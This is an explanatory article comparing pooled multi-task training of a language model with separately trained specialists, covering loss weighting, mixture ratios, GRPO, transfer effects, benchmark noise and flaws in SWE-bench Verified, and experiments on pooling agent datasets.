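# Training one model on pooled tasks or keeping separate specialists: data ratios, loss balancing and measured results

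## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Developers set these numbers by training the model first on a very large body of general text, then on the kinds of work they want it to do. When there are several kinds of work, they must decide whether to train one model on all of them or a separate model for each.

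A hypothetical team has training data for three tasks. For software repair, it has bug reports, each with the project's code and tests that distinguish a working fix from a broken one. For web browsing, it has recordings of a person or program completing an errand on a website. For function calling, it has user requests, each paired with the correct call to an outside program such as a calendar or payment service.

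The team can train one model on all of this data together, which is called pooled training. It can instead make three copies of its starting model, train each copy on one job, and keep all three in service, sending each request to the copy that fits. A model given further training on only one task or domain is called a specialist. A third option, called consolidation, is to train the three specialists and then combine them into a single model, either by arithmetic on their weights or by training a new model to imitate them. Consolidation starts with the same training as keeping separate specialists, so there are only two training routes, one in which the tasks share a training run and one in which each task has its own.

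### Learning from examples and learning from attempts

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce finished work, such as a correct fix or a recorded run that ended in the right purchase. At each token, the training software computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and close to zero for a confident correct prediction. The software then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Training repeats this many times, each time on a small random batch of examples.

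Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task, so it needs no finished answers. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and the update makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less so. To judge how good an attempt is, the algorithm needs a baseline to compare its reward with, because a reward of 1 carries little information on a task the model nearly always solves and a lot on one it nearly always fails. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model, which learns to predict the reward.

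*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model makes a group of attempts, with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. The advantage of attempt i is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the attempt receives that same number. Suppose the model tries one bug eight times and two of the fixes pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, no reward differs from the mean and the group gives the update no direction. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. The full objective also contains a clip, which limits how much the update can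 gain by moving a token's probability far from its old value, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used another algorithm from the same family, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. The reward was the fraction of a task's tests that passed, so an attempt that passed only some of them still earned partial reward.

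GRPO compares each attempt at a bug only with other attempts at the same bug, which is useful for a team considering pooling. Multiplying every reward in one domain by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, so a difference in scoring units does not by itself make training favor one domain. Joint RL (pooled training by reinforcement learning) can therefore put attempts from several domains in one batch and score each with its own domain's reward.

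The infrastructure around the rewards is harder to share. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that mathematics uses answers a program can check, software engineering needs sandboxes that execute code, instruction following and creative writing rely on scoring rubrics, and search agents need a web environment. Joint RL has to support all of these in one run, whereas separate runs let each domain keep its own set-up.

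Developers of large models have used both routes. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares the two, lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as trained with RL on mixed domains, and GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as trained in separate runs followed by consolidation.

### The pooled objective

Pooled training needs a single quantity to minimise. The usual choice is a weighted sum of the losses on the separate tasks, which Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, write in this form:

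L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ), where every w is positive and the w's add up to 1

θ is the set of all the model's parameters, K is the number of tasks, Lᵢ is the average loss on task i, and wᵢ is that task's loss weight. ("Weight" alone can also mean a model parameter, but "loss weight" always means wᵢ.) A team that cares most about software repair can give that task a larger loss weight, though the model will probably do worse on the other two tasks.

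It can get the same effect without touching the losses. Suppose that, for each training example, the software first picks a task at random, choosing task i with probability pᵢ, and then picks an example from that task. The expected loss of such a draw is

p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + … + p_K L_K(θ)

which is the weighted sum again, with the sampling probabilities in place of the loss weights. These probabilities are the mixture ratio, the share of the training data that comes from each task. If the team draws repairs twice as often as each of the other jobs, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter. Had it drawn the jobs equally often and doubled the loss on repairs, the expected total would have been the same three terms in the same proportions, multiplied throughout by 4/3. A common factor of that kind changes the length of a plain gradient step and leaves its direction alone.

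*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that upsampling and upweighting are equivalent when every step uses the whole dataset. Doubling the loss of one example then has the same effect as adding a second copy of it to the data. The proof also gives the loss weight that matches a given mixture, which is a task's desired share divided by its share of the raw data.

Suppose the team has 60,000 function calls, 30,000 repairs and 10,000 browsing runs. Sampling from the raw pool gives shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. To make the three jobs count equally, the team can draw each a third of the time, or keep the raw sampling and multiply the three losses by 0.56, 1.11 and 3.33. With small random batches, the two methods give the same gradient only on average. Li and colleagues show that weighting the losses gives noisier gradients, which affects the choice of ratios.

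Most teams use sampling. Fernandes and colleagues note that explicit loss weights are rare in large text models because sampling gives the same expected loss with much less engineering. The simplest scheme is to sample in proportion to the size of each dataset, but *Multi-Task Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2021), an overview of the field, warns that this favours the tasks with the most data. A team that concatenates its files is using this scheme, intentionally or not. In the example above, that gives function calling six times as much weight as browsing.

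### Why one task can help or harm another

Positive transfer is a gain on one task that comes from training on another, and negative transfer is a loss that arises the same way. Both are possible because the tasks use the same parameters. Suppose a training step on software repair moves the weights by −η·g, where g is the gradient of the repair loss and η is a small step size. Write h for the gradient of the browsing loss at the same point. To a first approximation, the step changes the browsing loss by

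−η (g · h)

where g · h means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the two tasks broadly want the weights to move the same way, and browsing improves although the model saw no browsing example. If it is negative, the repair step makes browsing worse. One can imagine either for the team's data. Reading an error message and trying something else is useful in both jobs, whereas a habit of answering with one short structured call, which function calling rewards, could spoil a repair that needs twenty steps of exploration. Specialists in separate training runs escape the harm and forgo the help.

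*Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) describes three possible problems with joint training besides conflicting gradients: tasks may need to be learned at different rates, one task may dominate training, and a sum of several losses may be harder to minimise than any one of them.

Researchers knew of these effects long before large language models. Sebastian Thrun in 1996 and Rich Caruana in 1997 worked with what is now called hard parameter sharing, in which all tasks use most or all of the same network. Under soft parameter sharing, each task keeps its own parameters, and training ties them loosely together. Duong and colleagues used this approach in 2015 to build a grammatical parser for languages such as Irish, which have little annotated text. They penalised the distance between corresponding weights in two networks, and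 the parser for the data-poor language improved substantially. Hard sharing had more mixed results. UberNet, a 2017 network for seven computer-vision problems, lost accuracy rapidly as the number of tasks grew.

Standley and colleagues took five vision tasks, including labelling the objects in an image, estimating depth and finding edges, and trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations. With the smaller of their two network designs, one network for all five tasks had a total loss 19% worse than five separate networks of the same size. When they shrank the separate networks until all five together took no more computation to run than the shared one, the shared network's total loss was 0.34% better. The result therefore depended on whether the comparison held the size of each network or the total computation constant.

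Training edge detection together with object labelling made edge detection 35% worse in the small network and 28% better in the large one. Across all pairs of tasks, the gains and losses in one network had almost no correlation with those in the other (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). Pairing similar tasks did not reliably help. Predicting the orientation of surfaces improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but surface prediction itself tended to get worse. When the researchers cut the training set to 5% of its size, most tasks did worse in pairs than alone, contrary to the common belief that pooling helps most when data are scarce.

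Dividing the tasks into groups worked best. A search over the trained networks picked a few, some covering several tasks and some only one, within a limit on total computation at run time. In all four experimental settings, the chosen set beat both the single shared network and the full set of separate ones. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, described this method as the only computational framework its authors knew for deciding which tasks to train together when there are more than two.

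These networks had between 4 and 17 million parameters and processed images, so their results are weak evidence about a language model thousands of times larger. But which tasks went well together depended on model size and data, which is a reason to distrust any fixed list of compatible tasks.

### Benchmarks and the software around the model

Teams use scores to tell whether transfer has helped or hurt, but an agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to repair a program or place an order.

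*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminus 2, a simple harness whose only tool is a command-line session inside an isolated container. At each step the model receives the terminal's current display and replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a statement of whether the task is complete. Other harnesses supply many specialised tools. The choice of harness can affect results much more than the choice of model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks in one set of software repairs, depending on the harness.

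Five benchmarks recur in the experiments on pooling and specialisation, and three of them correspond to the jobs of the imagined team.

- SWE-bench Verified presents 500 real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model must edit the project so that hidden tests pass, including tests that the rest of the code still works.
- WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), sets 812 errands on working private copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, and checks whether the agent achieved the goal by whatever path.
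- BFCL, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, tests whether a model can make function calls singly, in parallel and over several dependent steps, and whether it can refrain when no call is appropriate.
- AppWorld has 750 tasks across nine simulated everyday apps, and the model solves them by writing code that calls the apps' 457 interfaces, on average about ten calls per task according to *ProST* (2025).
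- Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 complete jobs at the command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system, each with tests that check the final result.

SWE-bench Verified is an imperfect test for this comparison. OpenAI selected its problems from the 2,294 issues in the original *SWE-bench* (2023) after software developers had screened out vague descriptions and unfair tests, but the screening was incomplete. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59% of the 138 problems in an audit of those models often failed still had serious flaws, and that every leading model tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. This prior exposure matters less when a pooled model and a specialist are trained from the same starting model, since both inherit it. Tests that reject correct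 fixes can still hide a real difference between the two.

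## Setting up a fair comparison

To compare the two approaches fairly, a team has to train both from the same starting model and score the results on the same tasks. For software repair, browsing and function calling, that means three specialists and one pooled model, plus a consolidated model if the team is considering one. The team should also score the starting model as the baseline for measuring gains. With the consolidated model included, running all six models on the three benchmarks gives 18 scores. These include each specialist's scores on the two tasks it was not trained for, which show any damage from narrow training.

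For their comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on a broad set of examples, then derived every later model from that checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). A specialist downloaded from elsewhere could differ from the pooled model in its starting point, data and training method, and readers could not tell from the scores how much each difference mattered.

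The harness has to be the same too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran two coding models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. In a minimal one, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview had trained in, they solved 34.9% and 34.4%. A shared harness can still favour one model, so it matters which harness each model was trained in.

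### What to hold equal

Suppose the team has 12,000 examples of each task and trains in batches of 120, so one pass over one task's data takes 100 steps. It can match the pooled model and the separate specialists in at least three ways.

| Held equal | Each specialist | Pooled model | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data per task | 100 steps on 12,000 examples | 300 steps on 12,000 examples of each job | Equal exposure to each job, but the pooled model gets three times the updates |
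| Steps per model | 100 steps on 12,000 examples | 100 steps on 4,000 examples of each job | Favours the specialists |
| Compute per model | 300 steps, three passes over its own data | 300 steps on 12,000 examples of each job | Favours the specialists, unless repetition makes them overfit |

Matching the data per task is usually the most informative choice, because the team has a fixed stock of data and wants to know how to use it. If every example takes the same compute to process, the pooled model and the specialists also use the same total compute. But if the pooled model beats a specialist under this rule, the gain may come from extra training rather than from the other tasks' data. Training a specialist for 300 steps on its own data is a useful check.

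Ma and colleagues gave the pooled model and the specialists roughly the same amount of data in each domain. The mathematics and instruction-following specialists each trained on about 175,000 attempts and the software engineering specialist on 150,000, while the pooled model used 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. If they had matched training steps instead, the pooled model would have had 62% as many attempts as the specialist in mathematics and 96% as many in software engineering. The mathematics figure is lower because each step of the pooled run used 2,048 attempts, of which 35% (about 717) were in mathematics, while each step of the mathematics specialist used 1,152.

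Domains with equal amounts of data can use different amounts of compute if attempts in one are longer. In the same experiment, a software attempt could run to 65,536 tokens and 50 rounds of interaction, against 32,768 tokens for a mathematics answer. Training methods can also differ in compute for the same number of steps. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained by SFT on specialists' recorded answers with one trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and a specialist scores every token. Both runs lasted five epochs (passes over the training prompts) and ended at nearly the same accuracy, but SFT used 26 GPU-hours and on-policy distillation used 383. Those figures exclude training the specialists and generating their recorded answers, both of which should be counted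 when comparing consolidation with pooling.

### The normalised score

Raw accuracies are awkward to average across tasks, because some tasks leave much more room for improvement than others. Ma and colleagues use a normalised score, the share of the specialist's gain that another model recovers:

normalised score = (s − start) / (specialist − start)

Here s is the accuracy of the model under test, and the other two terms are the accuracies of the starting model and the specialist on the same task. A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting model, and 1 means the model matches the specialist. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. The calculation for the pooled model, called Mix-RL, is below, with the mathematics and instruction-following accuracies each averaged over two benchmarks.

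| Domain | Start | Specialist | Mix-RL | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.95 | 59.22 | 58.23 | 8.28 / 9.27 = 0.89 |
| Instruction following | 63.43 | 86.95 | 84.79 | 21.36 / 23.52 = 0.91 |
| Software engineering | 35.80 | 51.20 | 48.80 | 13.00 / 15.40 = 0.84 |

The average is 0.88, so one pooled model recovered about seven-eighths of what three specialists had gained.

The score becomes unreliable when a specialist gained little, because the formula divides by a small number. Suppose specialists gain 20, 20 and 1 points on three tasks, and a pooled model gains 18, 18 and 3. Its normalised scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 3.0, which average 1.6, as if pooling were far better than specialising. If the pooled model had instead lost a point on the third task, a difference of four points, the average would be 0.27, as if pooling were far worse. The score is even more misleading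 when a specialist got worse. If the specialist lost one point and the pooled model lost two, the pooled model would score 2.0 on that task.

Xie and colleagues reduce the problem by adding up the gains before dividing. In the invented example, this gives 39/41, or 0.95, in the good case and 35/41, or 0.85, in the bad one. However, tasks with large gains then dominate the total. In both versions, a pooled model can also reach 1.0 by matching badly trained specialists, and scores measured against different specialists are not comparable. Neither version covers tasks outside the training data, for which Xie and colleagues report the average change in points separately.

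### How much of a gap is noise

If a model has an even chance of solving each of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

which means that about two runs in three on comparable sets of tasks would land within 2.2 points of the model's true rate. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error √2 times as large, 3.2 points. By the usual convention a difference counts as significant when chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which takes 1.96 standard errors, or 6.2 points. Smaller benchmarks need much larger gaps.

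| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error at 50% | Gap needed, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| AppWorld, normal test set | 168 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5.3 | 14.7 |

Ma and colleagues ran each SWE-bench Verified task once, so the 2.4-point gap between their specialist and their pooled model is well within the noise. An error of 2.2 points in the pooled model's accuracy alone would change its normalised score of 0.84 by 0.14. The paper's preferred method, a form of on-policy distillation, scored 0.055 higher than the pooled model overall, and eight software tasks account for 0.035 of that difference.

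The noise has two sources, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of tasks, since a different set of 500 bugs might have been easier. Prediction variance comes from the model, which can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeated runs on the same tasks reveal only prediction variance, and averaging them doesn't reduce data variance.

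Bjarnason and colleagues measured the prediction part of the variation directly. They ran three models in two harnesses, at two settings each, ten times on all 500 tasks. The standard deviation between runs of the same set-up was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable token, because rounding and how the hardware groups requests still alter some choices. In one pair of runs, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the wider search led to a working fix.

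Detecting a true difference of δ points four times out of five, at the 5% level, takes about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs per model, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the median σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at 9 runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. These numbers treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they establish which model is better on those tasks and leave open whether the result would hold on others.

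Results also vary between training runs. Xie and colleagues trained a pooled RL model with three random seeds in each of eight settings and measured how much of the specialists' gain it recovered. The standard deviation of that share ranged from 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points. The largest value is about the size of the 0.055 lead in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Repeated evaluations of a single trained model cannot reveal this variation.

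### Comparing two models task by task

Two models tested on the same tasks tend to find the same ones hard. A paired test uses this by comparing them one task at a time. In McNemar's test, only the tasks on which the models disagree count. Here is an invented result for 500 repairs:

| | Pooled model solves | Pooled model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist solves** | 240 | 16 |
| **Specialist fails** | 4 | 240 |

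The specialist solves 256 tasks (51.2%) and the pooled model solves 244 (48.8%). They disagree on 20 tasks, of which the specialist solves 16 and the pooled model 4. If the models were equally good, these 20 results would be like tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction (the p-value) would be 0.012. By the usual 5% standard, the specialist is better.

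The same two percentages can occur when the models agree on far fewer tasks. If the specialist alone solved 68 tasks and the pooled model alone solved 56, the gap would again be 12 tasks, but the p-value would be about 0.32. This case is more realistic for single runs. Wang found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At 50% on 500 tasks, the models would therefore disagree on about 125 tasks. Pairing would lower the threshold from 6.2 points to roughly 4.4, which is still too high to settle a gap of two points.

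Pairing works best when combined with averaging. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, as a specialist and a pooled model do, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. With one prediction per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's result over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail result per task, so it doesn't fit when there are several runs. The team can instead calculate the difference in average success on each task, then find the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of tasks.

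A high p-value does not show that two models are equal. On 168 AppWorld tasks, McClendon found 14 that only the jointly trained model solved and 13 that only a merged model solved, for a p-value of 1.0. But with 27 disagreements, the difference would have been significant only if the split had reached at least 20 to 7, a gap of 7.7 percentage points.

### Unequal tuning

Statistical tests cannot correct for a badly set up method. Xie and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could move SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points. They also note that it is unclear how much Ma and colleagues tuned each method they compared.

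A comparison is fairer when each method gets its own hyperparameter search, with about the same number of trials, than when all methods use the same settings, because the best learning rate differs between methods. The pooled model also needs a mixture ratio, while separate specialists need a search for each task.

The number of trials matters because picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. If five checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points above the true level on average. With twenty checkpoints, it will be about 2.8 points above. Choosing settings and checkpoints on a separate validation set, then running the test tasks only on the chosen model, avoids this inflation.

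### What SWE-bench Verified can still measure

OpenAI found flaws in 59% of the audited problems, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one particular implementation. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the problem description.

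The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit in February 2026 and stopped reporting results on the benchmark. In a comment on the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, one of the benchmark's creators put the record at 93.9% and called the benchmark saturated. A model with that score must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass such tests, so prior exposure is a likely reason.

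Code that passes the tests may also not be good enough to merge. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review AI-written fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ in the quality of their code.

SWE-bench Verified has no clean replacement yet. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" but still runs it on the 484 tasks that work reliably on its systems. Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits in February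 2026, which raised scores significantly, so results from before and after the upgrade are not comparable.

The benchmark therefore has little value left for ranking the strongest models. It can still be used to compare a pooled model with a specialist if both come from the same starting model and score well below the ceiling. If all three models fail the 82 flawed tasks, a gap of 12 tasks shrinks from 2.9 points on the 418 sound tasks to 2.4 points on the full set. The normalised score does not change, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. The comparison is not valid if one model's training data include fixes from the 12 projects that supply the benchmark's tasks, so a team should search its own data for them.

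### A checklist for published comparisons

- **Starting point:** Do all the models descend from one checkpoint, and do the authors report its score?
- **Budget:** Multiply steps by batch size by mixture ratio. How many examples of each task did the pooled model see, and how many did the specialist see? For a consolidated model, does the cost include training the specialists?
- **Tuning:** Did each method get its own search for a learning rate, with a similar number of trials, on tasks outside the test set?
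- **Test conditions:** Were the harness, temperature, token limit and list of tasks the same? Had only one of the models trained in that harness?
- **Size of the specialist's gain:** If it is only a few points, ignore the normalised score and read the raw accuracies.
- **Size of the gap:** Convert it from percentage points into tasks. With one run each on 500 tasks, a lead of ten tasks is weak evidence.
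- **Per-task results:** If the authors released them, count the disagreements and run McNemar's test.
- **Repetition:** Did the authors repeat the training, or only the evaluation?
- **Other abilities:** Do the authors report scores on tasks that none of the training data covered?

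## Supervised fine-tuning on pooled agent and coding data

Before a team can pool recorded agent runs, it has to put them in one format. One browsing dataset may store each web page as raw HTML and another as an accessibility tree, the simplified outline that screen readers use. A software dataset may store shell commands, file edits and printed output. If the team joined the files without converting them, the model would learn several incompatible ways of calling a tool, and the harness could execute only some of them.

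### A common format for recorded runs

*Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti et al., 2025) proposes a shared format, ADP, and converts 13 public datasets to it. ADP stores a run as a sequence of actions and observations. An action is a function call, a piece of code or a natural-language message. Function calls and code can include a description containing the agent's reasoning. An observation is either text, labelled as coming from the user or the environment, or the state of a web page.

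In one record from Code-Feedback, a dataset of programming conversations, a user asks for a Python script that calculates statistics. The assistant replies with a sentence of explanation and some code. The next message contains the program's output, but the original file gives it the same "user" label as the request. The converter relabels the output as coming from the environment, turns the code into a code action and keeps the explanation as the action's description. A second script rewrites the record for a particular harness. For OpenHands, a general harness for software agents, it turns the code action into a call to the tool that runs Python.

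With the intermediate format, each dataset and each harness needs only one converter. The 13 dataset converters take 4,892 lines of code, and the scripts for three harnesses add about 230. Separate converters for every pairing would take roughly 14,700 lines in total. Automatic checks then look for malformed tool calls, missing explanations and runs that don't end properly.

Runs converted to a target format can still contain written instructions that conflict with it. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, also removed such instructions when it pooled research, software and terminal runs.

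### What the pooled models learned from

The converted collection has 1.3 million runs, about 80% of them from a single dataset of short tool-use exchanges. Song and colleagues sampled that dataset very lightly so that it would not dominate. They also split the collection by harness. They trained models for OpenHands and SWE-Agent (a software-repair harness) on about 30,000 examples, excluding the browsing datasets. Models for AgentLab, a browsing harness, trained on about 20,000 examples from the browsing datasets alone.

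So no model in the study trained on the full pool. The equivalent for the imagined team would be one model for repairs and function calls and another for browsing. Song and colleagues made the split to avoid interference between the two kinds of work, but did not test whether training on the full pool would cause it.

Song and colleagues compared these pooled models with models trained on one source each. The training data included 5,000 runs on artificially created bugs from SWE-smith, 9,500 browsing runs from Go-Browse, and 1,900 runs on a mixture of small agent tasks from AgentInstruct. The benchmarks include AgentBench OS, which covers tasks in an operating system, and GAIA, which consists of research questions that require tools.

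| Benchmark | Starting model | Single source | Pooled data | Gap in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B | SWE-smith, 11.0% | 16.6% | 28 of 500 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B | Go-Browse, 16.0% | 20.1% | 33 of 812 |
| AgentBench OS | Qwen3-8B | AgentInstruct, 21.5% | 25.7% | 6 of 144 |
| GAIA | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentInstruct, 0.6% | 9.1% | 14 of 165 |

(The last two task counts are inferred from the published percentages.) Pooled training scored higher in all four comparisons. If each score comes from one run, the gaps on SWE-bench Verified and WebArena are about 2.6 and 2.2 standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The six-task gap on AgentBench OS is less than one standard error.

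On GAIA, the untuned model answered 12 questions correctly (7.3%). Pooled training raised that to 15, while training on AgentInstruct alone cut it to one. The gap between the pooled model and the specialist is large mainly because the specialist did so badly. The experiment shows that training on a narrow dataset can make a model much worse at other tasks, but it is weak evidence that pooling makes a model better.

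### Whether variety explains the gain

Song and colleagues attribute the gains to the diversity of the pooled data, but the pools were also larger. The browsing pool has about twice as many examples as Go-Browse. All of them are browsing examples, and 4,200 were recorded on WebArena's own sites, so the WebArena gain could have come from having more data for the same task. The coding pool also contains repair runs from two other datasets. Based on the published counts and sampling rates, it has about 9,000 repair examples, compared with the specialist's 5,000, so the gain on SWE-bench Verified could have come from the extra repair examples rather than from other kinds of task.

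A further experiment controlled for the amount of data by repeating the 5,000 SWE-smith runs about six times each, so that the specialist also had about 30,000 examples. It still scored 11.0%, which rules out the number of training steps as the explanation. However, the pooled model saw mostly distinct runs, so a better control would be to train the specialist on 30,000 different repair runs.

Comparisons at other model sizes also suggest that the advantage of pooling depends on which single source it is compared with. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in OpenHands, the pooled model scored 36.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 20.6% for a model trained on SWE-Gym, which has only about 500 runs. In the SWE-Agent harness, 32B models scored 40.3% with the pool and 40.2% with SWE-smith's 5,000 runs alone, while 7B models scored 20.2% and 15.2%. The pool's advantage over SWE-smith therefore fell from 5 points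 at 7B to 0.1 at 32B. The single-source scores here come from earlier publications, and differences in training could account for some of the gaps.

All of these scores are far below those of current models and are useful only for comparing training sets. At 32B, adding some 25,000 other examples made no measurable difference to repair, which may be acceptable to a team that needs one model for several jobs. The developer T-Tech likewise found that one shared SFT run nearly matched separate SFT for each domain.

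### Varying the number of sources with total data fixed

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) separate quantity from variety more cleanly. To rank 95 task sources, they first trained Qwen3-8B on each one separately, with 10,000 examples each time. A stronger model produced every recorded run in the same harness, so differences in format could not affect the ranking. They then divided 10,000 examples equally among the best 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sources.

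SWE-smith ranked first, and questions from SuperUser, a help site for computer users, ranked second. The table gives percentages on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, on TBLite (100 easier terminal tasks) and on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| 10,000 training examples from | SWE-bench Verified | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| SWE-smith, in the ranking of sources | 32.3 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
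| SWE-smith, in the mixing experiment | 30.7 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| SuperUser | 13.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| Best 2 sources | 29.0 | 18.1 | 7.1 |
| Best 4 | 29.3 | 17.0 | 8.2 |
| Best 8 | 28.0 | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| Best 16 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Best 32 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 6.0 |

Raoof and colleagues conclude that four to eight sources work best. The evidence for an overall advantage is weak, because the two SWE-smith models differ from each other by as much as the pooled and unpooled models do. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the SWE-smith models score 18.8 and 16.7, and the four-source model scores 18.2.

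The two-source model is more informative for a team with two jobs. It trained on half as many examples of each kind as the corresponding specialist, yet recovered about 90% of the SWE-smith specialist's gain on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it recovered about 60% of the SuperUser specialist's gain, though that share is uncertain because the benchmark has only 89 tasks. A team that already has 10,000 examples of each kind could train on all 20,000 instead of halving each set.

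Performance on SWE-bench Verified fell when the pool reached 32 sources. At that point each source contributed only about 312 examples, and the sources added later were also ranked lower, so the drop cannot be attributed to variety alone. With 100,000 examples and a 32B model, the best 4, 8 and 16 sources scored 45.3%, 49.0% and 40.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Increasing from 4 to 8 sources did not reliably improve results, and increasing to 16 lowered scores on all three benchmarks.

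The number of different tasks within each source mattered more at that scale. Growing the dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by recording new attempts at the same tasks brought no clear gain. One of the four sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had only 997 distinct questions. After Raoof and colleagues had a model rewrite these into more than 21,000 versions, the same increase in data added 7.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Since even new attempts at old tasks brought no clear gain, repeating SWE-smith's recordings six times in the ADP experiment was probably a poor substitute for new data.

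### Why counting sources is misleading

A study of ordinary instruction tasks explains why such experiments cannot isolate the effect of variety. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, generated eight types of question and exercise from one collection of neuroscience papers. They trained models on 6,000 examples divided equally among some of the types, then tested a type left out of training. Suppose its accuracy follows

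accuracy = μ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + γd

where μ is a constant, zᵢ is 1 if source i is in the mixture and 0 if not, βᵢ is that source's effect, d is the number of sources and γ is a supposed benefit of variety itself. Because d is the sum of the z's, adding one point to every β and subtracting one from γ leaves every prediction unchanged. No amount of data can tell the two apart. An average gain from more sources shows only that the average source helped, which is no reason to add all of them.

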